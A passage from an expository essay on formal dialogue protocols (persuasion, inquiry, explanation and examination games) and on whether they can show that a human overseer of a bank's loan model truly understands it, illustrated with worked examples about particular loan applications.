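The examiner can't find out by asking Olga, because the rules don't require anyone to defend a mere concession. If Peter asks her why she thinks the almanac is right, Krabbe counts this as a subtle straw man fallacy, because it treats her concession as a claim of her own. The rule is sensible in an argument, where it was Peter's job to support his forecast, but an examiner most needs to ask why someone accepts a claim.

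The overseer might also concede because she has run out of replies. In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge describe a simple persuasion protocol in which a software agent must concede if it cannot make the required move. They also distinguish agents by how easily each accepts a statement. A credulous agent accepts any statement backed by an argument. A cautious agent does too, unless it can build a stronger argument for the opposite. A sceptical agent accepts a statement only if the argument for it holds up against all the counterarguments the agent can build.

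These differences disappear if the agent knows nothing about the subject. It can then build counterarguments only from what the other side has said, and if the other side has been consistent, it cannot build any. So the sceptical agent accepts everything that the credulous one does. Similarly, a bank gains little by telling its overseer to be sceptical if everything she knows about the model came from the explainer.

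### Making the overseer defend a claim

An examiner learns more if the overseer has to do the persuading. The overseer then has to give reasons, and Walton adds that she can win only by arguing from premises her opponent accepts. If he doubts that the explanation is complete, she cannot convince him by quoting it again. She has to find something else he accepts and work out what follows from it.

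How much a persuasion dialogue reveals depends on the objections. In *Clarifying our Ideas in Persuasion Dialogue*, Forrai (2016) describes a teacher who recognises a student's standard objection and can repeat a standard reply from the literature. By contrast, a new and difficult objection forces the speaker to think of a new reply, and they may come away with a better grasp of their own view. This is close to the difference between recalling an explanation and reasoning with it. For example, the opponent might ask the overseer whether an explanation that names two reasons, income and debt, has ruled out a third. Repeating the two reasons would not answer the question. An overseer who reasons about the explanation will see that her argument needs the further premise that the list is complete, and that she has no evidence for it.

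Forrai also points out that people who know a subject well are unlikely to clarify their ideas by debating a novice. The opponent therefore has to know enough to challenge the overseer, but doesn't need a rival theory of the model, since Forrai grants that a partner who only raises doubts can also help people clarify their ideas.

Even with the roles reversed, the dialogue can end before it has revealed much. The opponent might concede at the overseer's first argument, letting her win with something she memorised. Or she might give up when he first asks why, which Krabbe also accepts as a correct dialogue. In his shortest example, Peter says that the skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and he answers, "Well, maybe not," which shows only that he would not defend his forecast.

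The rules can also hide gaps in the overseer's reasoning by making changes that she would otherwise have to work out herself. Suppose she argues that the explanation is complete and names only income and debt, so the model uses only those. If she later withdraws the claim that the explanation is complete, her argument no longer supports its conclusion. Krabbe suggests a rule that would then remove the argument's other premises from her commitment store, so that nobody wastes time disputing them. The store would end up the same whether or not she noticed the problem. To find out, before anyone updates the store, an examiner would have to ask her what else she must now give up.

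### How an inquiry works

Participants in an inquiry work together instead of trying to beat an opponent. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of an air-crash investigation, in which nobody yet knows what happened. Walton describes the aim as proving a statement, disproving it or showing that the evidence is insufficient to do either. The standard of proof is high because the participants want to avoid reopening the question later. In the strictest form of inquiry, they can't withdraw a statement once they have accepted it, whereas persuasion has to let people change their minds.

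In *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (2009), Black and Hunter turn a looser version of this into a procedure that two software agents can carry out. Each agent starts with a set of beliefs, which are either facts or rules such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". Each belief has a preference level, and level 1 is the most trusted. An argument is a minimal, consistent set of beliefs from which a conclusion follows, and it is only as strong as its least trusted belief. When an agent asserts an argument, the supporting beliefs enter its commitment store, where the other agent can see them and use them in its own arguments.

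The agents can hold two kinds of inquiry:

- An *argument inquiry* tries to build arguments for a conclusion. An agent opens it with a rule, say "if *a* and *b*, then *c*", and this creates a query store containing *a*, *b* and *c*. Both agents then look for arguments for anything in the query store. If another rule would yield *a*, they can open a further argument inquiry on that rule.
- A *warrant inquiry* tests whether an argument survives its counterarguments. The first argument for the topic becomes the root of a tree. The arguments that defeat it go beneath it, the arguments that defeat those go one level lower, and so on. As in Prakken's game, an argument survives if nothing answers it or if every argument directly beneath it falls.

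The protocol usually allows several moves, so Black and Hunter add a strategy that selects exactly one. An agent first looks for an argument that the protocol allows it to assert. If it has none, it looks for one of its rules on which it can open an argument inquiry. If it has neither, it moves to close. When several arguments or rules are available, the strategy picks one using an arbitrary numbering. The dialogue ends when one agent moves to close and the other immediately does the same.

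In their medical example, which they warn is not medical advice, one agent represents a patient and the other her surgeon. The patient's agent has three facts: she has breast pain, the pain does not follow her cycle, and she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent has two rules: such pain calls for a mammogram, and a pregnant patient should not have a mammogram. Neither agent alone can build an argument about mammograms.

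The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry on whether the patient should have a mammogram, and then an argument inquiry on the pain rule. The patient's agent supplies the two facts about her pain, and the surgeon's agent combines them with the rule into an argument for the mammogram. A second argument inquiry, on the pregnancy rule, produces an argument against the mammogram. This argument defeats the first because it rests on beliefs that are trusted more, so the warrant inquiry ends without a warranted argument for a mammogram.

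### What the proofs guarantee

Black and Hunter compare the result with what a single imaginary agent would conclude if it held both agents' beliefs, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. An inquiry is *sound* if it never accepts an argument that the imaginary agent would reject, and *complete* if it never misses one that the imaginary agent would accept. In a warrant inquiry, the argument being judged is the one at the root of the tree. Black and Hunter prove that every inquiry that follows their strategy ends and is sound and complete.

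The proofs assume that both agents follow the strategy and have finitely many beliefs, which do not change during the dialogue. They also assume that the agents never make up an argument or deliberately deceive, since each asserts only what it can build from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. Finally, they assume that the agents state their arguments in full, which people rarely do. An overseer might say "rejected, because of the debts" and expect her listener to fill in how large the debts must be. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, by Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, presents a later system for cases where the listener fills in something the speaker didn't mean.

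An inquiry can be sound in this sense and still reach a false conclusion. For example, if neither agent knows about the 20 unusual rejections, a sound and complete inquiry can conclude that the model uses only income and debt.

### An overseer with no beliefs

Suppose an overseer who knows nothing about the loan model joins an AI that knows everything about it and follows Black and Hunter's strategy. They want to know whether the model rejects application 4127, the one with good income and debt figures. For this example, let the unmentioned reason be a gap in the form. The AI has four relevant beliefs:

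- the form has a gap (level 1);
- if a form has a gap, the model rejects the application (level 1);
- the applicant's figures are good (level 1);
- if the figures are good, the model approves the application (level 2).

The dialogue could go as follows.

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer opens a warrant inquiry on "the model rejects application 4127". |
| 2–3 | The AI asserts that the model rejects it, because the form has a gap and the model rejects forms with gaps. The overseer has nothing to add and moves to close. |
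| 4–10 | The AI has a rule that points the other way, so it opens an argument inquiry on good figures. It builds the argument for approval by itself while the overseer moves to close three times. This argument relies on a level 2 belief, so it does not defeat the argument for rejection. |
| 11–15 | The overseer moves to close again. The AI opens an argument inquiry on the rule about gaps, and the overseer asserts that the form has a gap. Both then close this inquiry. |
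| 16–17 | Both close the warrant inquiry. |

The pair reach the right answer for the right reason, in a case where the bank's explanation gives the wrong answer. The inquiry is sound and complete. The overseer even states the crucial fact at move 13, because her strategy is to assert any relevant argument she can build, and she can build this one by copying a line from the AI's commitment store.

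The joint result of an inquiry doesn't show how much the overseer understands. If she has no beliefs, the union of her beliefs and the AI's is just the AI's beliefs. The union is the same if she knows a tenth or nine tenths of what the AI knows, because adding beliefs the AI already has doesn't change it. Black and Hunter rightly present it as a strength that their proofs hold however the beliefs are split between the agents, but this also means that a good joint result can't establish that the overseer understands.

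She may have learned something from watching, such as that gaps in the form matter. Black and Hunter's agents cannot learn this way because their beliefs are fixed. The transcript would not show whether she had learned anything, because it would be the same if she had not been paying attention.

The bank's actual overseer is certain that good figures lead to approval, so suppose she holds this rule at level 1. The argument for approval is now as strong as the argument for rejection, and in Black and Hunter's system a tie defeats an argument that has no further defence. The inquiry therefore finds no warranted argument that the model rejects application 4127, although the model does reject it. The inquiry is still sound and complete, because the imaginary agent has all her beliefs, including this mistake.

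In this case the joint failure reveals more about the overseer than the joint success did. Black and Hunter acknowledge that their benchmark is ideal only if the participants are equally expert. They suggest that when a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the right comparison might be what the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. If a bank applied the same comparison to its overseer and the AI, it would get better answers about applications, but it would be treating every overseer as though she had no beliefs.

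### Recording who supplied each premise

The commitment stores do not record where each premise came from. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, one agent asserts *b*, the other uses *b* in its next argument, and *b* is then in both stores. A bank could fix this by crediting each premise to whoever asserted it first. The overseer with no beliefs would then get no credit for the gap in the form, and the bank would see that the AI had supplied all the premises.

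The record would be less useful for an overseer who does know something. If the AI speaks first, it gets the credit for premises she could have supplied, and she cannot repeat an argument the AI has already asserted. The bank could make the AI wait until she has nothing more to say, but the query store would still give her hints, because it lists the statements that would complete the argument. For example, once she sees "the form has a gap" on the list, she knows that gaps matter.

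Supplying a premise is also different from seeing what follows from it. In the mammogram example, the patient's agent supplied three of the five premises and none of the reasoning. An overseer could read out an applicant's income, debts and postcode without any idea how the model uses them. She would also get credit for a rule she had memorised from the explanation. The bank could also record who combined the premises into an argument, but an argument she had memorised would look the same as one she had worked out.

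### Which is better for the overseer?

Persuasion and inquiry have different aims but similar rules. Parsons and colleagues found the same core steps in their protocols for both: one agent asserts something, the other accepts or challenges it, and the first answers a challenge by giving its grounds. Black and Hunter say that their warrant inquiries look very similar to Prakken's persuasion dialogues, and that the two differ in how participants choose among the legal moves. Participants in a persuasion dialogue choose whatever is most likely to win the other over, which may mean holding something back, while participants in an inquiry put forward everything that might affect the answer.

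The examiner should therefore interpret silence differently in persuasion and inquiry. If an overseer is defending an explanation and doesn't mention a weakness in it, she may have missed the weakness or may be keeping quiet about it. If she is following Black and Hunter's strategy in an inquiry and moves to close the dialogue, she has no relevant argument or rule left to offer. Inquiry would therefore reveal more if the examiner could be sure she was following the strategy, but he can't be, because the strategy depends on her beliefs, which he cannot see.

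Inquiry also lets the overseer admit that she doesn't know something without losing face. She can say that the evidence is insufficient, which would be the right answer if someone asked her whether the model ever uses anything besides income and debt. When nobody can support a statement in the query store, the participants can see exactly what they are missing. Inquiry also brings out what the AI knows. In the example above, the AI had to reveal the rule about gaps and build the best argument against its own conclusion. Inquiry looks much better than persuasion for teaching an overseer about a model, provided the AI follows the strategy.

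Persuasion is better than inquiry at finding objections because one participant wants to find them. Two colleagues who both believe the income-and-debt explanation could hold a friendly inquiry without opening the file on application 4127, but an opponent who wants to defeat the explanation has a reason to look for such a file. Forrai adds that a partner's objections guide the speaker's search for a better formulation, and that ideas tested this way often become clearer than those people judge alone.

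An audience would help too. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford question why people in a persuasion dialogue should have to defend every claim when challenged. Walton answers that a speaker who cannot support a claim looks weak to a neutral third party, so the requirement helps that party judge the two sides. An examiner could take this role and watch the overseer defend the model against a well-informed opponent. He would see more of her reasoning than if she had conceded to the explainer. However, under the rules he would judge who argued better, and she could out-argue a poor opponent without understanding the model.

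Persuasion and inquiry dialogues were not designed to measure one participant. Krabbe describes people's greater awareness of their own commitments as a side benefit of persuasion, and Forrai calls the clarification of their ideas welcome but accidental. An examiner needs a result that depends on the overseer's understanding and not on her partner's. However, a more skilful opponent can change the result of a persuasion dialogue, and a more knowledgeable AI can change the result of an inquiry. In examination dialogue, a type not included in the table of six, the questioning is about what the respondent knows.

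## How can an explanation dialogue check that understanding was passed on?

An overseer usually learns about a model through an explanation dialogue, in which an explainer tries to pass on understanding of a fact that both sides already accept. An examination dialogue could then check whether the explanation worked. In this kind of dialogue, a questioner draws out a respondent's position to test what they know or expose an inconsistency. Douglas Walton combined the two kinds of dialogue in a theory he developed between 2004 and 2011.

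Walton distinguishes explanations from arguments by asking whether the statement at issue is in doubt. "Cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes" is an explanation, because nobody doubts that cows digest grass. When the bank's overseer asks why the model rejected an application, she already knows that it did, so she wants an explanation. If she asks why she should think the model is fair, she wants an argument.

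Walton's 2004 account sets several conditions for a successful explanation. The explainer must know something that the questioner doesn't and have a fair idea of what she already understands. The explainer must also supply a chain of reasoning that ends in the fact she asked about, and she must understand every premise and step. Finally, she must come to understand what she previously did not, which Walton calls the transfer condition.

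Early expert systems, programs that answered questions from a store of specialist knowledge, often just printed the inferences behind their conclusion. This did not always help users who lacked that knowledge. Alison Cawsey's program EDGE gave users a button marked "what?" to click when they were confused. The program then guessed the cause of the confusion and tried to clear it up. The button only helps people who notice that they are confused. The bank's overseer finds the income-and-debt explanation clear, so she would not click it.

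In Walton's main example, Arlene shows Bob how to use the office photocopier, including how to make two-sided copies. Bob's next two-sided copy will show whether he understood her. An overseer who approves a loan model may never face such an obvious test, so the dialogue has to include one.

The 2004 paper gives no method for judging whether understanding was transferred. It models a person's understanding by their commitment store, the set of statements they have committed to in the dialogue. This makes understanding easy to track, but the model cannot represent someone who accepts every step of an explanation and still cannot use it.

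Walton then turned the theory into a formal system called CE. The explainer asserts a fact, the questioner asks for an explanation, and the explainer either attempts one or admits that it can't. The questioner can then ask for more or say that she understands. The 2011 version has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. It tests whether understanding was transferred by using a dialectical shift, a change from one type of dialogue to another within the same conversation. Here the dialogue changes from an explanation to an examination of the questioner, similar to Scriven's test with new questions. By adding this examination, Walton in effect conceded that the questioner's saying "I understand" is not enough to show that she does.

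### Moves and stores in the extended system

In 2015 Arioua and Croitoru rebuilt CE inside Prakken's framework so that players can return to earlier points in the dialogue. Each player has an explanatory model, a finite record of which statements explain which. Arioua and Croitoru leave open what makes one statement explain another because theorists disagree about it.

They also added two stores that CE did not have. The explainer has a commitment store, and the questioner has a store of what she has *not yet* understood. In the table, *p* and *q* are statements and *G* is a set of statements.

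| Move | Player | Meaning | Possible replies | Effect on the stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assert *p* | explainer | reports a fact that both accept | explain *p* | adds *p* to the commitment store |
| explain *p* | questioner | asks for an explanation of *p* | attempt, inability | adds *p* to the not-understood store |
| attempt *G* for *p* | explainer | explains *p* by the statements in *G* | positive, negative | adds *p* and everything in *G* to the commitment store |
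| inability *p* | explainer | has no explanation of *p* | none | none |
| positive *p* | questioner | says that she understands the explanation of *p* | none | removes *p* from the not-understood store |
| negative *q* or *G* | questioner | says that she does not understand one statement, or the whole explanation | explain *q*, if she named one statement | none |

The dialogue ends when the questioner says "positive" about the topic, or when the explainer admits that it cannot explain the topic. As in Prakken's game, players may not give the same reply to a move twice or reply to their own moves, though in the paper's worked example the questioner follows a "negative" with a request for an explanation. She cannot retract a declaration that she understands an explanation.

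Another rule prevents circular explanations, much as Mackenzie's game DC prevents circular arguments. An explanation may not contain any statement in the not-understood store.

Arioua and Croitoru prove that a dialogue always ends if each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation contains finitely many statements. They represent the moves as a tree, with each reply below the move it answers. The two conditions keep the tree's width finite. Its depth is also finite, because the explainer's model is finite and the players can neither repeat themselves nor revoke a declaration of understanding. The proof guarantees that the dialogue ends, but not that the questioner understands. In the longest possible dialogue, the questioner asks about every statement, gets an explanation each time and still understands nothing.

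### A short explanation of one rejection

Suppose the overseer asks the explainer about application 2051, an ordinary rejection. The dialogue needs four statements:

- REJECTED: the model rejected application 2051.
- WEIGHS: the model weighs income against debt.
- HIGH: this applicant's debts are too high for his income.
- SHARE: his loan repayments take up more than half of his income.

| | Player | Move | Explainer's commitment store | Overseer's not-understood store |
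|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainer | assert REJECTED | REJECTED | empty |
| 2 | Overseer | explain REJECTED | REJECTED | REJECTED |
| 3 | Explainer | attempt WEIGHS and HIGH for REJECTED | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH | REJECTED |
| 4 | Overseer | negative HIGH | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH | REJECTED |
| 5 | Overseer | explain HIGH | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH | REJECTED, HIGH |
| 6 | Explainer | attempt SHARE for HIGH | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH, SHARE | REJECTED, HIGH |
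| 7 | Overseer | positive HIGH | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH, SHARE | REJECTED |
| 8 | Overseer | positive REJECTED | REJECTED, WEIGHS, HIGH, SHARE | empty |

At move 6, the explainer could not have answered, "The applicant's debts must be too high, because the model rejected him." REJECTED was still in the not-understood store, so the rule against circles forbade that answer. The explainer had to offer something new, and SHARE was a useful answer.

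After move 8 the not-understood store is empty, and Arioua and Croitoru count the dialogue as a success.

### What an empty store proves

In this dialogue, only the overseer's own moves change the not-understood store. Her requests add statements to it, and her declarations remove them. Moves 7 and 8 don't require her to know anything. The stores would end up the same whether she could now predict the result for a new applicant or just wanted to end the dialogue.

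WEIGHS never enters the store because she doesn't ask about it, even though it is the statement that leaves out the reason for the 20 odd rejections. The store can only list gaps that she has noticed and mentioned.

The system also makes success easier for an overseer who asks less. If she had said "positive REJECTED" at move 4, the dialogue would have succeeded in half the time. If she had asked about HIGH and understood the answer but forgotten to say so, her final "positive" would have ended the dialogue with HIGH still in the store. The system would have recorded a failure, although she had learned more.

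A dialogue can even succeed after a single move. To avoid redundant requests, the system lets the questioner ask for an explanation only if she doesn't already have one, and it doesn't check whether the one she has is correct. Suppose the explainer asserts that the model rejected application 4127, which had good income and debt figures. The overseer hasn't opened the file and assumes the applicant owed too much. Since she already has an explanation, she may not ask for another. She has no legal move left and her store is empty, so the dialogue has succeeded under the rules.

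The other way to empty the not-understood store is through argument. After any attempt at explanation, the players can shift to Prakken's persuasion game and argue about one of the statements in the explanation. In the paper's example, an explanation of why coal is black includes the statement that the earth is more than a million years old. The questioner, who may find this implausible, asks for a justification, hears two arguments and concedes. When the explainer wins such an argument, the statement leaves the store, although a concession shows only that the questioner accepts the statement.

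The main weakness is that Arioua and Croitoru assume a prudent questioner, who declares that she understands only when she is sure. They acknowledge that this assumption is too restrictive for someone who has the illusion of understanding and deserves a second chance, but they keep it for simplicity. Their general definition of a shift would allow a shift to Walton's examination, but they work out only the shift to argument in detail.

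### Revocation and a compulsory examination

Suppose the overseer opens the file on application 4127 a week later. She sees good figures and a rejection, realises that WEIGHS can't fully account for the decision, and wants to reopen the explanation she accepted.

To allow this, a designer would have to change three parts of the system. The protocol would have to permit a "negative" after a "positive". The effect rules would have to make a "negative" put the statement back into the not-understood store, since it currently adds nothing there. And a "positive" about the topic could no longer permanently close the dialogue. Every dialogue would probably still end, even though Arioua and Croitoru mention the ban on revoking in their argument for termination. Players still couldn't give the same reply to the same move twice, so the overseer could change her mind only once about each explanation.

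Revocation only helps an overseer who discovers her own mistake. An overseer who never opens the file, or who has the illusion of explanatory depth and feels no need to look again, needs someone else to question her, whether or not she asks for it.

The simplest way to make an examination compulsory would be to have "positive" trigger a shift to an examination instead of immediately removing the statement from the store. The statement would be removed only if the overseer passed. Arioua and Croitoru's system lets players shift to another dialogue only straight after an attempt, so the designer would also have to allow a shift after a "positive" and specify how the examination's result updates the store. An empty store would then reflect an examiner's judgement of the overseer instead of her own.

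In the dialogue about application 2051, the examiner might respond to move 8 by asking what the model would have done if the applicant had paid off most of his loans. An overseer who could reason with the explanation would answer correctly and pass, but one who had only memorised it might get stuck, and REJECTED would stay in her store.

Neither overseer would predict the rejection of application 4127, and the examiner would notice this only if he checked their answers against the model's recorded decisions. It therefore matters who conducts the examination, because an explainer that checked answers only against its own explanation would pass an overseer whose understanding had the same omissions.

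In a long dialogue, the questioner may say she understands dozens of statements, and examining her on each one would also be tedious. A bank could examine her only on the topic, but if she failed, the result wouldn't show which of the statements below it she had misunderstood.

### Examining the explanation instead of the listener

In CE, the examination tests the person who received the explanation. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, use examination mainly to test the explanation itself. The questioner asks why something happened, and the explainer tells a story. When the questioner finds an anomaly in the story, the explainer tries to explain it. If the questioner is satisfied, the dialogue ends. If not, she probes deeper, and the two exchange examination moves until the story passes or fails the examination. She may attack inconsistencies in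 the explainer's earlier answers, as a lawyer does when testing a witness.

Such an examination could expose what the bank's explanation leaves out. If the overseer questioned the explainer about application 4127, it would have to account for a rejection that income and debt cannot explain. But she has to find the anomaly first. Bex and Walton, following the cognitive scientist Roger Schank, think that people make sense of events through scripts, their stored knowledge of how things normally go. We can't make sense of a man who orders a hamburger and then hands the waiter his trousers until we learn that the waiter spilled hot soup on them. In the overseer's script for a rejection, someone with large debts and a modest income applies and the model turns them down. Almost every rejection fits this script, and only someone who reads the files will notice the exceptions.

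The system has ten moves, five for arguing and five for explaining. Players may argue for a statement only if the other player doesn't yet accept it, and may explain a statement only if both accept it. When a "why?" could be a request for either an argument or an explanation, the system shifts to an examination of the person who asked, but only to find out which she meant. She still judges for herself whether she has understood an explanation, and nobody checks the positive or negative response she gives.

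Bex and Walton also show that a ban on circular explanations can be too strict. As a diabetic gains weight, his body produces more insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight. A good explanation of this process has to be circular because the process is. Arioua and Croitoru's rule would block that explanation if the questioner had asked about both the weight and the insulin. Lending could involve a similar loop if one bank's rejection lowered an applicant's credit score and the lower score led to the next rejection.

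### A protocol built from real conversations

These systems came from theorists' ideas about how explanation ought to go, but Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) based the protocol in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* on transcripts. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each piece of text by hand as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation or an acknowledgement, then grouped the labels and built the protocol from the sequences they found.

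The resulting protocol lets people ask follow-up questions repeatedly and pause the explanation to argue before returning to it. It has no rules about commitments, because the researchers could not observe any in the transcripts. They also found no separate examination. The closest step in their protocol is the listener's own statement that they have understood.

This may have a lot to do with whose conversations they studied. Journalists and judges are there to ask questions, and a lawyer who has just explained a point to the court can't quiz the judge on it. Transcripts of driving lessons or medical training would probably contain more tests of the listener. An overseer resembles the judge because she has authority over the system that explains itself to her, so she is unlikely to be tested unless somebody requires it.

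Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people who played a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a competitive railway-building game. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and predicted where he would build next. A hidden human operator put these predictions into words, while the players thought they were chatting with the program. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, parts of the dialogue overlapped, for instance when an argument began before the previous exchange had finished.

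The operator was also following the protocol, so one side of every conversation was likely to fit it. The experiment also measured only the order of the moves. In one dialogue, the program predicts that the opponent will build from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objects that the opponent is going to El Paso, and the program confirms that his gaze has now moved there. This exchange fits the protocol, and the player may well have been right about El Paso, but it doesn't show whether she understood how the program made its predictions, which the researchers did not test.

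### When the explainer wins

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) combines explaining, questioning and persuading in a single protocol, so players never have to switch between dialogues. The explainer states an explanation, and the questioner must begin by asking about it or denying it. After that, both sides can state, ask and deny things in turn. When one side runs out of such moves, it concedes or rejects the other's last point and leaves. If it concedes, the other side wins, and if it rejects the point, the result is a draw.

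They prove two theorems about this protocol. The first is that the explainer wins or draws exactly when its explanation belongs to an *admissible* set of arguments, which is a set where no argument attacks another and every attack on a member is answered by an argument in the set. The second is that whenever the explainer wins, the dialogue has four desirable properties, one of which is a transfer of understanding.

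The proof of this property is short. Before the dialogue starts, the participants agree on an ontology, which Castagna and colleagues describe as the state of the world, the language and the logic. They therefore share an understanding of the topic and can transfer it.

This proof doesn't depend on what happens during the dialogue, because the participants make their agreement before the first move. It would hold even if the questioner stopped listening after the second move. If the overseer and the explainer agree only on what "income", "debt" and "rejected" mean, she may still have no idea how the model works. If they also agree on how the model works, the dialogue didn't give her that understanding, because she had it before she asked her first question.

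Suppose the explainer states that the model rejected an applicant because of his debts. The overseer asks how the model weighs debts against income, and the explainer answers. The overseer can't think of an objection, so she concedes and leaves. The explainer has won, and the second theorem therefore implies that the overseer now understands the rejection.

Castagna and colleagues discuss education dialogues, which other researchers had formalised earlier. In these dialogues, a tutor tests a learner by asking questions to which the tutor already knows the answers. Castagna and colleagues left this quizzing out because their own protocol focuses more on persuasion. They also leave the question of how people rate the explanations to future user studies.

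Other recent work has not settled how to confirm understanding inside the dialogue. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes an earlier protocol that relies on double acknowledgement, in which the questioner acknowledges that she is satisfied with the explanation and the explainer acknowledges her acknowledgement. The second step adds no evidence, since the explainer relies only on what she just said. By contrast, *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) measures people's objective understanding with questionnaires validated by a physicist and the head of a sleep laboratory. These do test the person, but they are not moves in a dialogue game, so they have no effect on any store.

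*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) considers dialogues in which an AI agent must account for its actions to someone who will judge it. That person can ask why the agent acted as it did, and what would have happened if it had had different knowledge, norms or ways of reasoning. The paper says that this phase still needs a protocol, and it lists both the rules and the participants' strategy as open challenges. Here too, the agent answers the questions. The overseer's questions could also be evidence of what she understands, but none of these protocols uses them that way. For example, an overseer who asks whether the model would have approved application 4127 if the form had been complete has noticed that income and debt don't explain the rejection.

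## Which questions force an overseer to show a position?

An examiner learns little from an overseer who answers "it depends" or agrees with whatever the examiner suggests. The examiner needs questions that make the overseer take a position, and the theory of examination dialogue is largely about how to find them.

*Discovering Inconsistency Through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, 2005) proposes adding examination dialogue to Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue. In an examination dialogue, a questioner tests a respondent's knowledge or consistency, as in oral exams, the cross-examination of witnesses and political interviews. Unlike someone seeking information, the questioner may already have beliefs about the topic, and unlike someone trying to persuade, he may not want to change the respondent's mind. For example, the bank's examiner can ask what the model did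 with application 4127 with the decision log open in front of him. *Credibility and its Attacks* (Venant, Asher and Dégremont) describes the same thing in political debates, where a politician may ask a question he knows the answer to in order to get his opponent to commit to an answer.

Examination also differs from hostile interrogation. Walton (2003), in *The interrogation as a type of dialogue*, classes interrogation as a kind of information-seeking and analyses the bargaining and deception it involves. Deception would not help in a bank's interrogation protocol, because an examiner learns nothing from a trick question that catches competent and incompetent overseers alike.

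Theorists disagree about what type of dialogue an examination is. Walton and Krabbe's 1995 book briefly mentions it as a kind of inquiry. Walton's *Examination dialogue* (2006) concentrates on questioning expert opinion, especially in law, and treats examination as a mixture of information-seeking and persuasion. In *About Old and New Dialectic* (2007), Krabbe and van Laar point out that the real issue is whether the examinee deserves to pass, though the two sides may argue about the subject. They count the examination as inquiry if she has an open mind about whether she deserves to pass, and as persuasion if she maintains that she does. An examinee who is trying to persuade has a reason to hide what she doesn't know.

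### Three arguments in a triangle

Dunne and colleagues represent the topic as a map of arguments, some of which attack others. Each argument also promotes a value, such as fairness or low cost, and people may rank these values differently. An attack succeeds unless the person ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still accept different arguments.

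In their example, *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z*, and *z* attacks *x*. The arguments *x* and *z* promote value *A*, and *y* promotes value *B*. They give only the letters, but the example fits a decision the bank might face after somebody discovers application 4127. Let *A* be fairness, let *B* be low cost, and let the arguments be:

- *x*, or UNFAIR: the model is unfair, because it turns away some applicants with good figures.
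- *y*, or KEEP: the bank should keep the model, because it costs much less than a team of loan officers.
- *z*, or RECHECK: loan officers should recheck every rejection, so that nobody loses a loan unfairly.

UNFAIR attacks KEEP because unfairness is a reason to drop the model. KEEP attacks RECHECK because the officers' salaries would use up the savings. RECHECK attacks UNFAIR because the officers would approve the people the model wrongly turned away.

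If the overseer ranks fairness above cost, KEEP's attack on RECHECK fails, so RECHECK stands. RECHECK defeats UNFAIR, the only argument that could defeat KEEP, so KEEP stands too. If she ranks cost above fairness, UNFAIR's attack on KEEP fails, so KEEP stands. KEEP defeats RECHECK, the only argument attacking UNFAIR, so UNFAIR stands too.

| Ranking | Successful attacks | She accepts | She rejects |
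|---|---|---|---|
| fairness above cost | *x* on *y*, *z* on *x* | KEEP, RECHECK | UNFAIR |
| cost above fairness | *y* on *z*, *z* on *x* | KEEP, UNFAIR | RECHECK |

She has to accept KEEP under either ranking. Under the first, she keeps the model and pays for the rechecks. Under the second, she keeps the model, admits it is unfair and does nothing about it.

### What the examiner can catch

The examiner does not know the overseer's ranking. He can *ask* about each argument once, and she can accept it, deny it or decline to comment. He then ends the dialogue with one of three moves:

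- *Found*: he states her view of an argument on which she declined to comment.
- *Resolve*: he picks out some of her definite replies and states that at least one of them cannot be right.
- *Concede*: he can do neither, and she wins.

He may play "found" or "resolve" only if he can justify it. With three arguments, the dialogue lasts at most seven moves: three questions, three replies and the final move.

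If the overseer denies KEEP, the examiner plays "resolve", because no ranking allows her to deny it. If she declines to comment on it, he plays "found", because she must accept it. Her only safe reply is to accept KEEP, and what happens next depends on the other two arguments.

| Replies on UNFAIR and RECHECK | Examiner's last move |
|---|---|
| accepts both, or denies both | resolve |
| comments on only one | found |
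| accepts one and denies the other | concede |
| declines to comment on either | concede |

The overseer wins with only three of the 27 possible combinations of replies to the three questions, and one of those three may be a lie. If she ranks fairness first, she really accepts RECHECK and rejects UNFAIR. She can report the opposite and the examiner will never catch her, because someone who ranks cost first would honestly give the same answers. She can do this on a map of any size by choosing a ranking that isn't hers and giving the answers that go with it.

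She does have to lie selectively. If she misreported all three views, she would deny KEEP and lose, and she would also lose if she refused to comment on anything.

An overseer with something to hide therefore has to work out where silence is safe. Silence loses if every ranking that fits her other replies gives the same verdict on the argument. Dunne and colleagues note that deciding whether a silence loses is coNP-complete. She can prove that a silence is safe by finding two rankings that fit her other replies, one that accepts the argument and one that rejects it. To prove that it loses, she may have to check every ranking, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. Five values have 120 possible rankings, while fifteen have more than a trillion.

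This result gives the examiner limited protection, because it concerns the worst case and a computer can go through 120 rankings almost instantly. The examiner also has much the same problem as she does, because to justify a "found" he has to show that her silence left only one possible view.

Dunne and colleagues choose the questions by translating the map into a logical formula that is true only when the accepted arguments fit some ranking. Each reply fixes part of the formula. The examiner looks for questions whose replies either make the formula impossible to satisfy or leave only one way to satisfy it. Dunne and colleagues expect that an examiner who cannot ask about every argument will have to choose each question based on the earlier replies.

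The model suits a politician dodging a question better than an overseer who may not know the answer. When the examiner plays "found", he has worked out a consequence of the overseer's views that she may never have considered. A bank would need to permit "I don't know" as a reply and mark it differently from a refusal.

### Asking how she defends a claim

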